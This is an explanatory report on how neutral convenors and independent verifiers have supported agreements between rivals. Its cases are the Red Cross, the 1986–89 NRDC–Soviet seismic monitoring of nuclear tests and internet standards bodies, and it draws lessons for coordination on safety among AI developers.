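# Neutral convenors and independent verifiers in agreements between rivals: precedents for AI developers

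## What convenors and verifiers do, and why rivals need them

Rival firms and rival states sometimes agree not to do something that each could profit from alone, such as testing a weapon or tracking people online. These agreements often rely on an outside body. A convenor invites the parties, sets the agenda and runs the negotiation, without being a party to the deal. A verifier collects evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments and reports what it finds. Scientists, charities, industry groups, auditors and governments have filled these roles in fields from nuclear testing to diamonds. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators into their offices.

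Each rival would accept restraint if the others did, but none can see whether the others are holding back. A party that holds back alone bears the full burden and gains little safety, because the others carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls this a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others moved ahead. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation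 GovAI described its first reaction as rather negative, but noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

Some of Anthropic's new commitments depend on what rivals do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. But its policy says that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to know whether that condition holds. A verifier could supply that information.

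States are in the same position. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that if only one country takes care with its AI systems, it will weaken its own industry and may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that evaluating another country's models could ease a race by building trust that everyone is moving as slowly as agreed.

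Public support from AI companies for slowing down has been easier to find than proof that they will do it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Within days, ABC News, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated effort. Some technology leaders also disagreed, bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*.

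### Five jobs that people often confuse

"Independent oversight" can mean convening, drafting the rules, holding confidential information, verifying, or sanctioning. A body that does one of these jobs well may be useless at another.

A convenor needs to be acceptable to the parties more than it needs expertise, since they have to be willing to attend. Drafting an agreement takes technical knowledge, and the wording determines how much anyone can check later. After two and a half years under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the capability thresholds it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it expected. When models came close to a threshold, the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. It now recommends that developers across the industry instead make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. This leaves room for judgment, but Anthropic acknowledges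 that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Under this standard, a verifier has to assess an argument, which is more open to dispute than a count of missiles.

Rivals will often show an outsider information they would never show each other. The outsider has to keep it from the other parties and pass on only what the deal allows. The level of detail it releases matters. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report to the European Commission on how competitors sustain an unspoken cartel, notes that professional associations sometimes publish data on prices or output. Figures for individual firms make a cheat easier to identify than industry totals do. An outsider that releases only totals therefore protects its members' secrets but makes it harder to tell which of them is cheating.

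Verifying involves more than receiving reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). With a verifier, someone outside the company makes that choice. Gaps in coverage can still make verification fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part, and some checks would miss AI systems that a state runs out of public view for cyberattacks or disinformation.

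A sanction is any harm a party suffers for breaking a commitment, such as expulsion, bad publicity, a higher insurance premium or a legal award against it. The verifier does not have to impose sanctions itself, and often has no power to. The table shows which bodies can do which jobs.

| Body | Jobs it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity or campaign group | Convening, drafting, verifying if the parties let it in, publicity | Cannot compel access; a campaigning record may put off one side |
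| Academy | Convening, technical drafting, holding data | Seldom has staff for continuous inspection; no power to punish |
| Trade association (a nonprofit that an industry's firms fund and govern) | Convening its members, drafting, pooling data, expulsion | Answers to the firms it would have to discipline; competition law restricts what its members may discuss |
| Multi-stakeholder body (firms and civil society, sometimes with governments, share the votes) | Drafting, commissioning checks, suspending members | Slow to decide; weaker if one group leaves |
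| Commercial auditor | Verifying, holding data | Often takes its fee from the firm it audits |
| State | All five, with legal force behind the last | May favour its own firms; in a deal between states it is a party |

Real schemes mix these bodies. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) places about fifty sets of business standards on a "Governance Triangle", with states, firms and non-governmental organisations at the corners, according to how large a share each group has in running the scheme. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, is placed with the firms. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds is in the middle because all three groups have a substantial share. The triangle is a good first sorting, but a single point doesn't show which group does which task. Abbott and Snidal warn that a group may play different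 roles in different parts of one scheme. For example, firms might draft the rules and a charity might inspect, while nobody punishes violations.

Punishment tends to be the weakest part of these schemes. Most are voluntary, so they depend on consumers, campaigners, investors and corporate customers to reward firms that comply. Abbott and Snidal judge this pressure to be weaker and less certain than state action.

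### What detection delay does to a deal

A small example shows how much depends on how quickly the verifier detects cheating. In every period, two rivals each choose between restraint and racing. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A party that races while the other restrains gets 5. Suppose the verifier detects cheating after k periods, and both parties then race in every later period.

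Let d be the weight a party puts on the next period relative to the present one. At d = 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for nine tenths of the same payoff today. Keeping the deal for ever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Cheating brings 5 in each of the first k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

[5(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d).

Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. That reduces to 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

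d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each period before the deal collapses. The denominator is what the cheat loses per period when undetected cheating gives way to an open race. Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same threshold for two firms that split a cartel's profit equally. In their case, a firm that undercuts the other has the whole market for some number of periods before its rival can react.

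| Periods before the breach comes to light (k) | Smallest d at which restraint pays | Same threshold as an interest rate per period | Cheat's average payoff per period at d = 0.9 (restraint gives 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% | 2.38 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% | 3.87 |

Faster detection lets less patient parties keep a deal. If each period is a month, a yearly inspection works only between rivals who care almost as much about next month as about this one, while a monthly check can work between rivals who discount the future steeply. For a party with a discount factor of d = 0.9, the deal survives a detection delay of six periods but fails at seven.

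The relevant delay runs from the breach to the other side's response, so it does not end when the breach is discovered. Ivaldi and colleagues note that even detailed data may help little if they come out after a long delay. Firms that can rarely change their prices are also slow to retaliate, however much they know. If a verifier finds a breach in a week but takes a year to clear its report for release, the delay is about a year.

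A heavy sanction can make up for a slow verifier, up to a point. In the example, with d = 0.9 and a delay of twelve periods, a party gains by cheating. Removing that gain would take a one-off penalty of about 31 on discovery, roughly ten periods' worth of the payoff from restraint. Someone also has to be willing to impose the penalty. According to the Ivaldi report, retaliation deters only if it hurts the cheat enough and the others still find it in their own interest to carry it out after the breach. Threats that would hurt the punisher as much as the cheat tend to fail the second condition.

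False alarms damage a deal in a different way, by shortening the cooperation that honest parties can expect. If the verifier wrongly reports a breach with probability f in each period, and every report ends the deal, d(1 − f) replaces d in the condition. At d = 0.9 with no false alarms, the deal is worth 20 more than racing over its whole life. A false-alarm rate of 10% per period cuts that advantage to about 10.5. If breaches also take twelve periods to detect, a rate above about 5.6% makes the deal unsustainable even between parties who value the future as much as the present.

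Forgiving doubtful cases does not work either. In one model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, demand occasionally vanishes, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or a rival undercut it. If firms let every bad period pass, each would undercut the other and blame the market. The best they can do is start a price war that lasts just long enough to deter cheating. A verifier that can tell an accident from a breach spares the parties some of these wars, but better evidence usually takes longer to gather, so fewer false alarms may mean a longer delay.

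A deal is harder to sustain when one firm might make a breakthrough and drive the other out, because that risk, like false alarms, makes future cooperation worth less. With a 20% chance of this per period, the threshold for d rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. That model assumes that cheating does not improve a firm's odds of the breakthrough. In an AI race it presumably would, so the true threshold is likely to be higher. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had already made progress drastically faster, and a developer who believes that has reason to give less weight to the distant future. Deals are also harder to sustain among more firms. In a price cartel, going from two firms to three raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.67, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking its rivals' shares. This result applies only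 loosely to AI, since safety is not a fixed profit that rivals divide.

Rivals still need a convenor, whatever the arithmetic. Even among very patient parties, mutual racing remains stable once it has begun, because neither side gains by stopping alone. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that theory can identify which outcomes would hold, but not which one an industry will reach. They add that firms with differing products may find an agreement easy to enforce but almost impossible to reach, because they lack a shared idea of what counts as a breach, such as whether a Christmas promotion would break a tacit agreement on prices. The convenor and whoever drafts the rules have to move the parties from racing to an agreement.

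All of this is the economics of collusion, which competition authorities study to prevent it. A safety agreement between AI companies would hold for much the same reasons that a cartel holds.

### Neutrality and independence: the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, works on both sides of wars and has had to define its terms carefully. In a memorandum on its confidentiality, the ICRC (2016) describes neutrality as not taking sides in a conflict or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies, and avoiding acts that others might perceive as taking sides. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, without discriminating among them. Independence means freedom from the influence of states, international organisations or anyone else who might apply pressure.

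A body that stands between rivals is neutral if it takes no side between them, and independent if no party controls its money, staff or findings. An organisation can be one without the other. A trade association's secretariat may treat all members alike even though they jointly set its budget, which makes it neutral but not independent. A campaign group that refuses industry money may be independent of every company but openly hostile to one. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that independence helps an organisation both to be neutral and to be seen as neutral. For a verifier, impartiality would mean holding each party to the same test.

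The ICRC's main working method is confidential reporting. Its staff visit prisons and conflict areas, write up what they find, and send the report only to the authority responsible. A standard clause forbids the recipient from sharing the contents, commenting on them publicly, or letting anyone use them in legal proceedings without the ICRC's written consent. Confidentiality helps the ICRC enter places that would otherwise be closed to it and talk frankly with the people who can stop an ongoing abuse. It also gives some safety to staff, who travel without armed protection.

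Courts have upheld the ICRC's confidentiality. In 1999 a prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted a former ICRC employee to testify. The judges refused, holding that the organisation's right to withhold such evidence is absolute, so they could not weigh it against the needs of the trial. The decision, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, covers what staff learn in their official functions but not what they learn privately. The International Criminal Court later wrote the exemption into its rules for the ICRC alone. Under those rules, the court can consult the ICRC when the evidence is very important, and can admit the same facts from anyone who gathered them independently.

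National law is less consistent. By April 2015 the ICRC had privileges and immunities in 103 countries. In a ruling that the ICRC also reproduces, a military commission at Guantánamo Bay observed that neither the American statute nor the executive order on the organisation's status specifically protects its work product from disclosure.

In return for access, the ICRC keeps much of what its staff see confidential. It does issue public statements, but it gives its reports on places of detention only to the authorities that run them, and war crimes trials may have to do without its staff as eyewitnesses. Whether this confidentiality is as necessary as the ICRC maintains is hard to test. In its memorandum, the ICRC is arguing its own case, and it predicts how warring parties would act if they feared disclosure without citing a case in which disclosure led a prison to shut out its staff. The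 Yugoslavia tribunal did hear evidence on the question and was persuaded that the confidentiality is necessary.

Rivals who want to restrain each other cannot copy the ICRC's arrangement in full. The ICRC seeks to change the conduct of the authority it visits, so only that authority needs to read the report. In a mutual agreement, the other side also needs to know about violations. If the verifier tells only the party that broke the deal, k in the worked example is infinite and cheating is worthwhile. A verifier between rivals therefore has to release at least a verdict, even if it keeps the evidence confidential. It also could not count on the same protection in court, because the tribunals tied the ICRC's exemption to its role under the Geneva Conventions and declined to extend it to others.

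### Questions to put to each case

The cases differ in almost everything, from seismometers in a desert to fire doors in a garment factory. Six questions make them comparable.

- Who convened the parties, and did the convenor have a stake in the terms?
- Who paid the convenor and the verifier, and could a party cut off the money after an unwelcome finding?
- What could the verifier see? Documents that a party has picked out are weaker evidence than a site, a machine or a set of raw data that the verifier chooses for itself.
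- What could it publish, how soon, and did anyone hold a veto over the text?
- What did a breach cost, and who had both the power and the motive to make the offender pay?
- Did a state stand behind the deal? It need not run the scheme to do so. Abbott and Snidal use the word "orchestration" for the ways in which governments convene, support and steer private regulators, and they found that most international schemes were getting very little of it.

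## Scientists who monitored a nuclear test site, 1986 to 1989

In July 1986 a team of American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They came on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a New York environmental charity that often sued the US government. The US and Soviet governments had argued since the 1950s about whether anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. NRDC and its partner, the Soviet Academy of Sciences, tried to answer the question by building a small monitoring system.

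By then, scientists from the two sides had been meeting unofficially for almost thirty years. The physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, amid public alarm in Britain over nuclear testing. Participants came as individuals, without a government mandate, and often kept the meetings out of the press. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, such meetings allowed frank discussion and helped lay the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American and Chinese AI scientists have since held unofficial talks too.

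Pugwash struggled to be seen as neutral. American critics called it a Communist front, and Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of recent Pugwash histories. Governments also interfered. The Chinese government controlled its own delegation, and in the early 1960s the US State Department forbade members of one official advisory board to pursue contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Some American participants deliberately stayed close to the White House because this made them more credible to their foreign counterparts.

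The organisers of the 1986 project met mostly through newer channels of the same kind. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), three physicists who took part, begin *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* with an exchange of open letters on missile defence between the Federation of American Scientists and a new committee of Soviet scientists. The committee's head, Evgeny Velikhov, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev.

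### How a legal test could look three times too large

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

American analysts had to infer the yield of a Soviet test from the seismic waves it sent through the earth. They used a formula of the form

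m = a + b log Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and they depend on the local rock. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain, the United States had declassified enough of its own yields to fit the formula accurately for its test site in Nevada. But the crust and upper mantle differ from place to place, and an explosion at Semipalatinsk produces stronger waves than the same explosion in Nevada.

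Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published constants for hard rock at both sites:

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A Soviet test at exactly the legal limit has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who puts that figure into the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.082 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.669, a yield of about 467 kilotons.

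| True yield at Semipalatinsk (kilotons) | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.20 | 38 |
| 44 | 5.68 | 150 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 467 |

With the Nevada constants, every Soviet test above 44 kilotons looks like a violation. The experts argued about how large a correction to make, but one that is too small still produces a false accusation. An analyst who allowed for half the difference between the sites would read the 150-kiloton test as about 265 kilotons. Even with the right constants, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

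American seismologists disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit. Some, mostly with ties to government, calculated that it had done so several times, while others, including Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, held that it never had. In their Russian-language history, *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) write that this disagreement let the Reagan administration pick whichever view suited it. The Soviet government did not help its own case when its censors cut articles about the alleged violations, including those that argued there had been none, out of Western journals bound for Soviet libraries.

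### A private agreement that needed two governments

Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and urged the United States to follow. Washington refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*, from February 1987, lists Washington's reasons: the Soviet Union was ahead in its testing programme, compliance would be hard to verify, and the American arsenal needed updating.

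Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had already thought of placing seismometers around the Nevada site to identify secret American tests. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he said he had expected nobody to fund the idea because it would seem to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested placing seismometers in both countries. Cochran then drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but a Soviet embassy official insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to join the moratorium. This addition turned a request that both leaders could have accepted into a Soviet demand, and by Cochran's account it ended the plan.

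The idea survived because Velikhov had been considering a similar one. He and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and on 28 May Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement. Time's *Public Squabbles, Private Deal* described it as two hastily typed pages with little detail and two typographical errors. The agreement provided for three seismic stations near the Soviet test site and equivalent stations near the American one, staffed by scientists from both countries. *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a news report from July 1986, reported Cochran as saying that the stations would run for a year, after which the parties would decide whether to continue.

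Both sides needed their governments' consent. Before the workshop, DeWind and Cochran briefed the US State Department, whose deputy secretary replied with a short letter asking them to bear American policy in mind. They took this as consent. In Moscow, according to Amramina and Pilipenko, both the defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. When the American team arrived on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials said the team had no permission to go to the test site. Cochran resolved this by agreeing to a memorandum stating that "the recording of the tests of nuclear weapons is not necessary" to the research.

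The seismologists' paper *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that the team set up the first station on 9 July. On the same day, the Communist Party's Central Committee passed a resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), that endorsed the project and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. The committee also told the party's propaganda department to publicise the work in *Pravda* and on television.

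NRDC's money came from private sources, which made it independent of both governments. Three American foundations gave half a million dollars each soon after the signing, and others followed. The *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), by NRDC, put NRDC's costs for the first year at $2.4 million. NRDC's neutrality is harder to defend than its independence. The same report calls NRDC an "honest broker", yet gives the project's purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, a conclusion that Gorbachev wanted and Reagan did not.

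The seismologists who took the measurements were more detached. One of them, from the University of California, San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he wanted to distance himself from any political leanings NRDC might have. He strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives beyond science, but thought the experiments were worth doing. Their detachment probably gave the results more weight than a campaign group could have.

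### What the stations could record

The Soviet stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, in a triangle 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. At first the scientists used portable instruments on the surface. In 1987 they replaced these with more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise. The American and Soviet teams exchanged their raw records directly, so neither had to rely on the other's summary.

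But the Soviet government decided when the instruments ran. In February 1987, with the moratorium about to end, Soviet officials ordered the Americans at Karkaralinsk to switch off their equipment for at least three days. The order came a few days after Cochran had asked Gorbachev in person for permission to keep recording during the next test. Jacob Scherr, an NRDC lawyer at the station, told reporters he was not surprised, because the Soviets had already said the equipment would have to be off during a test. Soviet testing resumed on 26 February. By December the Soviet Union had carried out 19 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

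Under these terms, the stations could check a moratorium but not a limit on yield. While the moratorium lasted, waves from a secret explosion at Semipalatinsk would have reached the instruments within about a minute, and fast detection makes a deal much easier to keep. The Americans could also tell from an order to switch off that a test was coming. But they could not measure that test's yield, and the governments were arguing about the yields of Soviet tests.

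### What the rock showed

The scientists studied yield indirectly, by measuring how well the local rock carries seismic waves. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, earlier regional recordings came from stations in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed geologically active terrain to reach them. Stations inside Kazakhstan let the scientists avoid that problem.

In September 1987 the scientists set off three chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues list two shots of 9 tons, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. The Semipalatinsk formula predicts 2.92 for that size and the Nevada formula predicts 2.26, so the measurements fit the Semipalatinsk formula far better. This is only a rough check, because it applies both formulas to explosions thousands of times smaller than a large nuclear test. The third shot, of 20 tons, blew out through the surface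 and had a magnitude of only 2.7, which shows how much the signal depends on how the charge is buried.

Amramina and Pilipenko report that, at the same distance, waves from an explosion at Semipalatinsk should be more than twice as large as waves from an equal explosion in Nevada, because the Kazakh rock absorbs less of their energy. In the worked example, the difference between the two formulas at 150 kilotons corresponds to a factor of about 2.5.

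The best evidence on yield came from the governments. In a joint experiment in 1988, they set off one nuclear explosion at each site and measured the yields close to the blast. Using those results, Soviet and American specialists concluded that no test at Semipalatinsk had ever exceeded 150 kilotons. Amramina and Pilipenko both have posts at the institute that was NRDC's Soviet partner, so they have some stake in this conclusion. But *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a re-analysis, also found that the magnitudes of tests at Semipalatinsk fit the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s very well. NRDC's stations helped to explain why the accusations were wrong, but did not settle the matter alone.

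### The US government's objections

American objections to seismic monitoring predated the Reagan administration. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House text from the Ford Library, says that the government had spent over $300 million in a decade on telling explosions from earthquakes and still wanted some on-site inspection. The seismologists replied that explosions produce more high-frequency waves than earthquakes do, and that their new instruments could record those waves. Amramina and Pilipenko report that in Kazakhstan the recording needle once jumped two minutes before a scheduled explosion. Many people there thought the blast had gone off early, but one American seismologist immediately recognized a distant earthquake.

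Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge cavern to muffle it. Von Hippel and colleagues recall claims that this would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. An American experiment in Mississippi salt in 1966 reduced it by a factor of about 60 at low frequencies, and by less at high ones. A larger Soviet test in 1976 reduced it by a factor of about 30.

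By the Semipalatinsk formula, a 5-kiloton bomb muffled by a factor of 60 gives the same signal as about 21 tons of explosive in solid rock. Muffled by a factor of 300, it gives the same signal as about 2.5 tons. The stations in Kazakhstan could reliably detect about 10 tons, so they would have detected the bomb at a factor of 60 but might have missed it at 300.

Mines also set off explosions of this size, and in the early 1990s some experts expected mining blasts to swamp any monitoring network with false alarms. Khalturin and colleagues found that seismic networks detected about a hundred times fewer blasts than expected from the amount of explosive in use, mainly because mines tend to fire many small charges in sequence, which makes weak waves.

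The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method in which a crew runs a cable down a borehole close to the bomb and calculates the yield from the speed of the shock wave along the cable. Critics replied that CORRTEX works poorly below about 75 kilotons. It also requires the testing country to let foreigners drill beside its bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests.

The administration would give the Soviet seismologists visas to visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test range only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a public critic of NRDC's project, was among the officials who insisted on this condition. The Soviets answered that seismologists were the wrong delegation for that. In November 1986 the seismologists had to choose the sites without visiting them, working in California with material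 from American colleagues. NRDC said it could run the stations even if no Soviet scientist ever saw them, but the network near Nevada started work only in early 1988, about eighteen months after the first station in Kazakhstan.

The administration was therefore delaying an experiment in verification, even though it cited verification as a reason to refuse a moratorium. NRDC saw the visa condition as a bargaining tactic to push Moscow towards better measurement of permitted tests and away from a ban. That seems plausible, and it fits the administration's other stated reason for refusing the moratorium, which was that it needed tests to update its weapons, a need that better seismometers would not remove.

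### A radar and a warhead

Velikhov used the project to open other secret sites. After the 1987 explosions he took the American visitors, including three members of Congress, to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government said the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was meant to direct missile defences in battle. The visit's findings embarrassed both governments. The visitors measured the spacing of the radar's receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long for directing missile defences. But it was an early-warning radar where the treaty forbade one, and two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

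On 5 July 1989 NRDC and the Academy tried to detect a nuclear warhead on a ship. Arms negotiations had stalled over sea-launched cruise missiles because American officials said nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. The Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a single nuclear missile in its launchers, and the scientists ran seven experiments. In November Cochran wrote that the US government had opposed the exercise and had not acted on its promise at a 1987 summit to begin joint experiments.

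The results were mixed. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) describes an American gamma-ray detector that identified the warhead from 70 centimetres away. Soviet helicopters with neutron detectors picked it up from about 70 metres. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009), in a paper also titled *The Black Sea Experiment*, write that the Soviet navy used this helicopter system. Two other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead, and the scientists agreed that shielding or a nearby reactor could hide a warhead. In his 2026 interview, Cochran said of a ban on such weapons, "I knew you couldn't verify it," and explained that he had seen a chance to do some experiments.

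The measurements also put secrets at risk. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of recording and posted a KGB officer to enforce the limit, but the Americans stretched it to about 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods. The Americans concluded that readings this short could not reveal a warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and Cochran later heard that scientists at an American weapons laboratory had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the data with their own designs. Anyone who hosts a verifier faces this risk, because the owner of a secret cannot easily judge what an expert could learn from the data.

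After the experiment, Cochran proposed to General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore. Powell declined, partly because there was no effective way to verify compliance. Even so, in 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each pledged to remove such weapons from surface ships. Both sides did so over about two years, without a treaty or joint checks.

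### How much the project changed

Participants in the seismic project credit it with influencing Congress. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the US House of Representatives, which voted on 8 August 1986 to stop funding tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union also refrained from such tests. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who devised the measure, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had expected it to fail. The vote came a month after the first station opened, and NRDC reported that several moderate members had seen the project as a sign of change in Moscow. This is good evidence that the project had some influence, though it comes from people who wanted the credit. The House then dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate.

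The link to later agreements is weaker. Congress did not enact a moratorium until October 1992. That law also required talks on a full ban, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the Semipalatinsk site had closed, so the stations were at most one cause among several.

The first agreements suited the American government better than they suited NRDC. NRDC had wanted to show that a ban was possible, but the governments used verification to make continued testing acceptable. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging* noted in July 1986 that Moscow had approved the expedition shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. In December 1987 they agreed to test CORRTEX and seismic methods together. On 25 September 1990 the Senate consented to the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty, with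 extensive new rules for verification. But van der Vink and Paine record that the Bush administration declared that these would have to operate for an undefined period before it would consider further limits.

Historians have not settled how much the scientists mattered. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that transnational networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet arms policy. He rejects the view that their effect was negligible and that Reagan alone deserves the credit for ending the Cold War. He worked in Soviet archives, which makes his case stronger than one based on participants' memories. Yet one archival document he singles out as particularly valuable is a report on Pugwash by the head of the Soviet group, who was trying to justify continued government support and so had a strong reason to exaggerate. In the 2019 reviews,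 Lodovica Clavarino suggested that historians should still evaluate how Pugwash and similar bodies affected states' military policies, and pointed out that regimes also influenced the scientists.

In Kazakhstan, the Americans and their Soviet hosts influenced each other. Gorbachev had stopped testing before NRDC arrived, and Cochran says openly that Velikhov used the Americans to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. The project probably mattered most as a way for a reforming faction to overcome its own ministries, and it might never have started under a different Soviet leader. Its data remained useful after its political role ended. Once the seismologists had what NRDC needed, Paine drafted legislation that quietly moved the work to the US Air Force, which paid the American team to continue for another year or two.

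## Technical standards bodies and the failure of Do Not Track

NRDC had to put instruments in Kazakhstan because a country could gain from a secret nuclear test. Many agreements between rivals involve no such temptation. Two companies that make network equipment both lose customers if their machines cannot exchange data, so both want to follow the same specification and mainly need help choosing one. Internet standards bodies have helped competitors do this for decades, with no inspectors and hardly any power to punish. Between 2011 and 2019 one of them, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), tried and failed to use similar methods on a harder problem, getting advertising companies to stop tracking people who asked them not to.

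### How engineers from rival firms settle on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. It has no members. Anyone can join its working groups, and participants act as individuals, even if their employers have a stake in the result. Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, sets out the route to a standard:

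1. An author posts a draft in public. It lapses after six months unless someone revises it or the group sends it forward, and no vendor should claim to comply with it.
2. A working group debates and revises the draft in open meetings and on public mailing lists.
3. When the group broadly agrees, it recommends the draft to the steering group, the engineers who oversee all the working groups.
4. The steering group announces a "last call" of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment.
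5. If the steering group approves, the IETF publishes the text as a Proposed Standard.

An IETF Proposed Standard does not usually need a working implementation, but promotion to a higher level requires one. Under the 1996 rules, at least two teams had to build the specification independently, and their versions had to work together. If nobody could show this for an optional feature, the feature had to be removed. A draft replacement for the rules (Salz and Bradner, 2026) keeps this test and also requires widespread deployment. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed the draft as still under review in July 2026. Requiring working code limits how far a firm can get by lobbying, because someone outside the firm must also build its design successfully.

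The IETF decides by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a chair should look for unanswered objections rather than count supporters. Asking whether anyone cannot live with a proposal tends to bring out the serious problems, whereas asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. The group must consider each objection properly and give a reason for its answer, but it does not have to do what the objector wants. In meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, which gives a rough idea of opinion without a head count. Resnick thinks humming should be used to start a discussion and never to end one.

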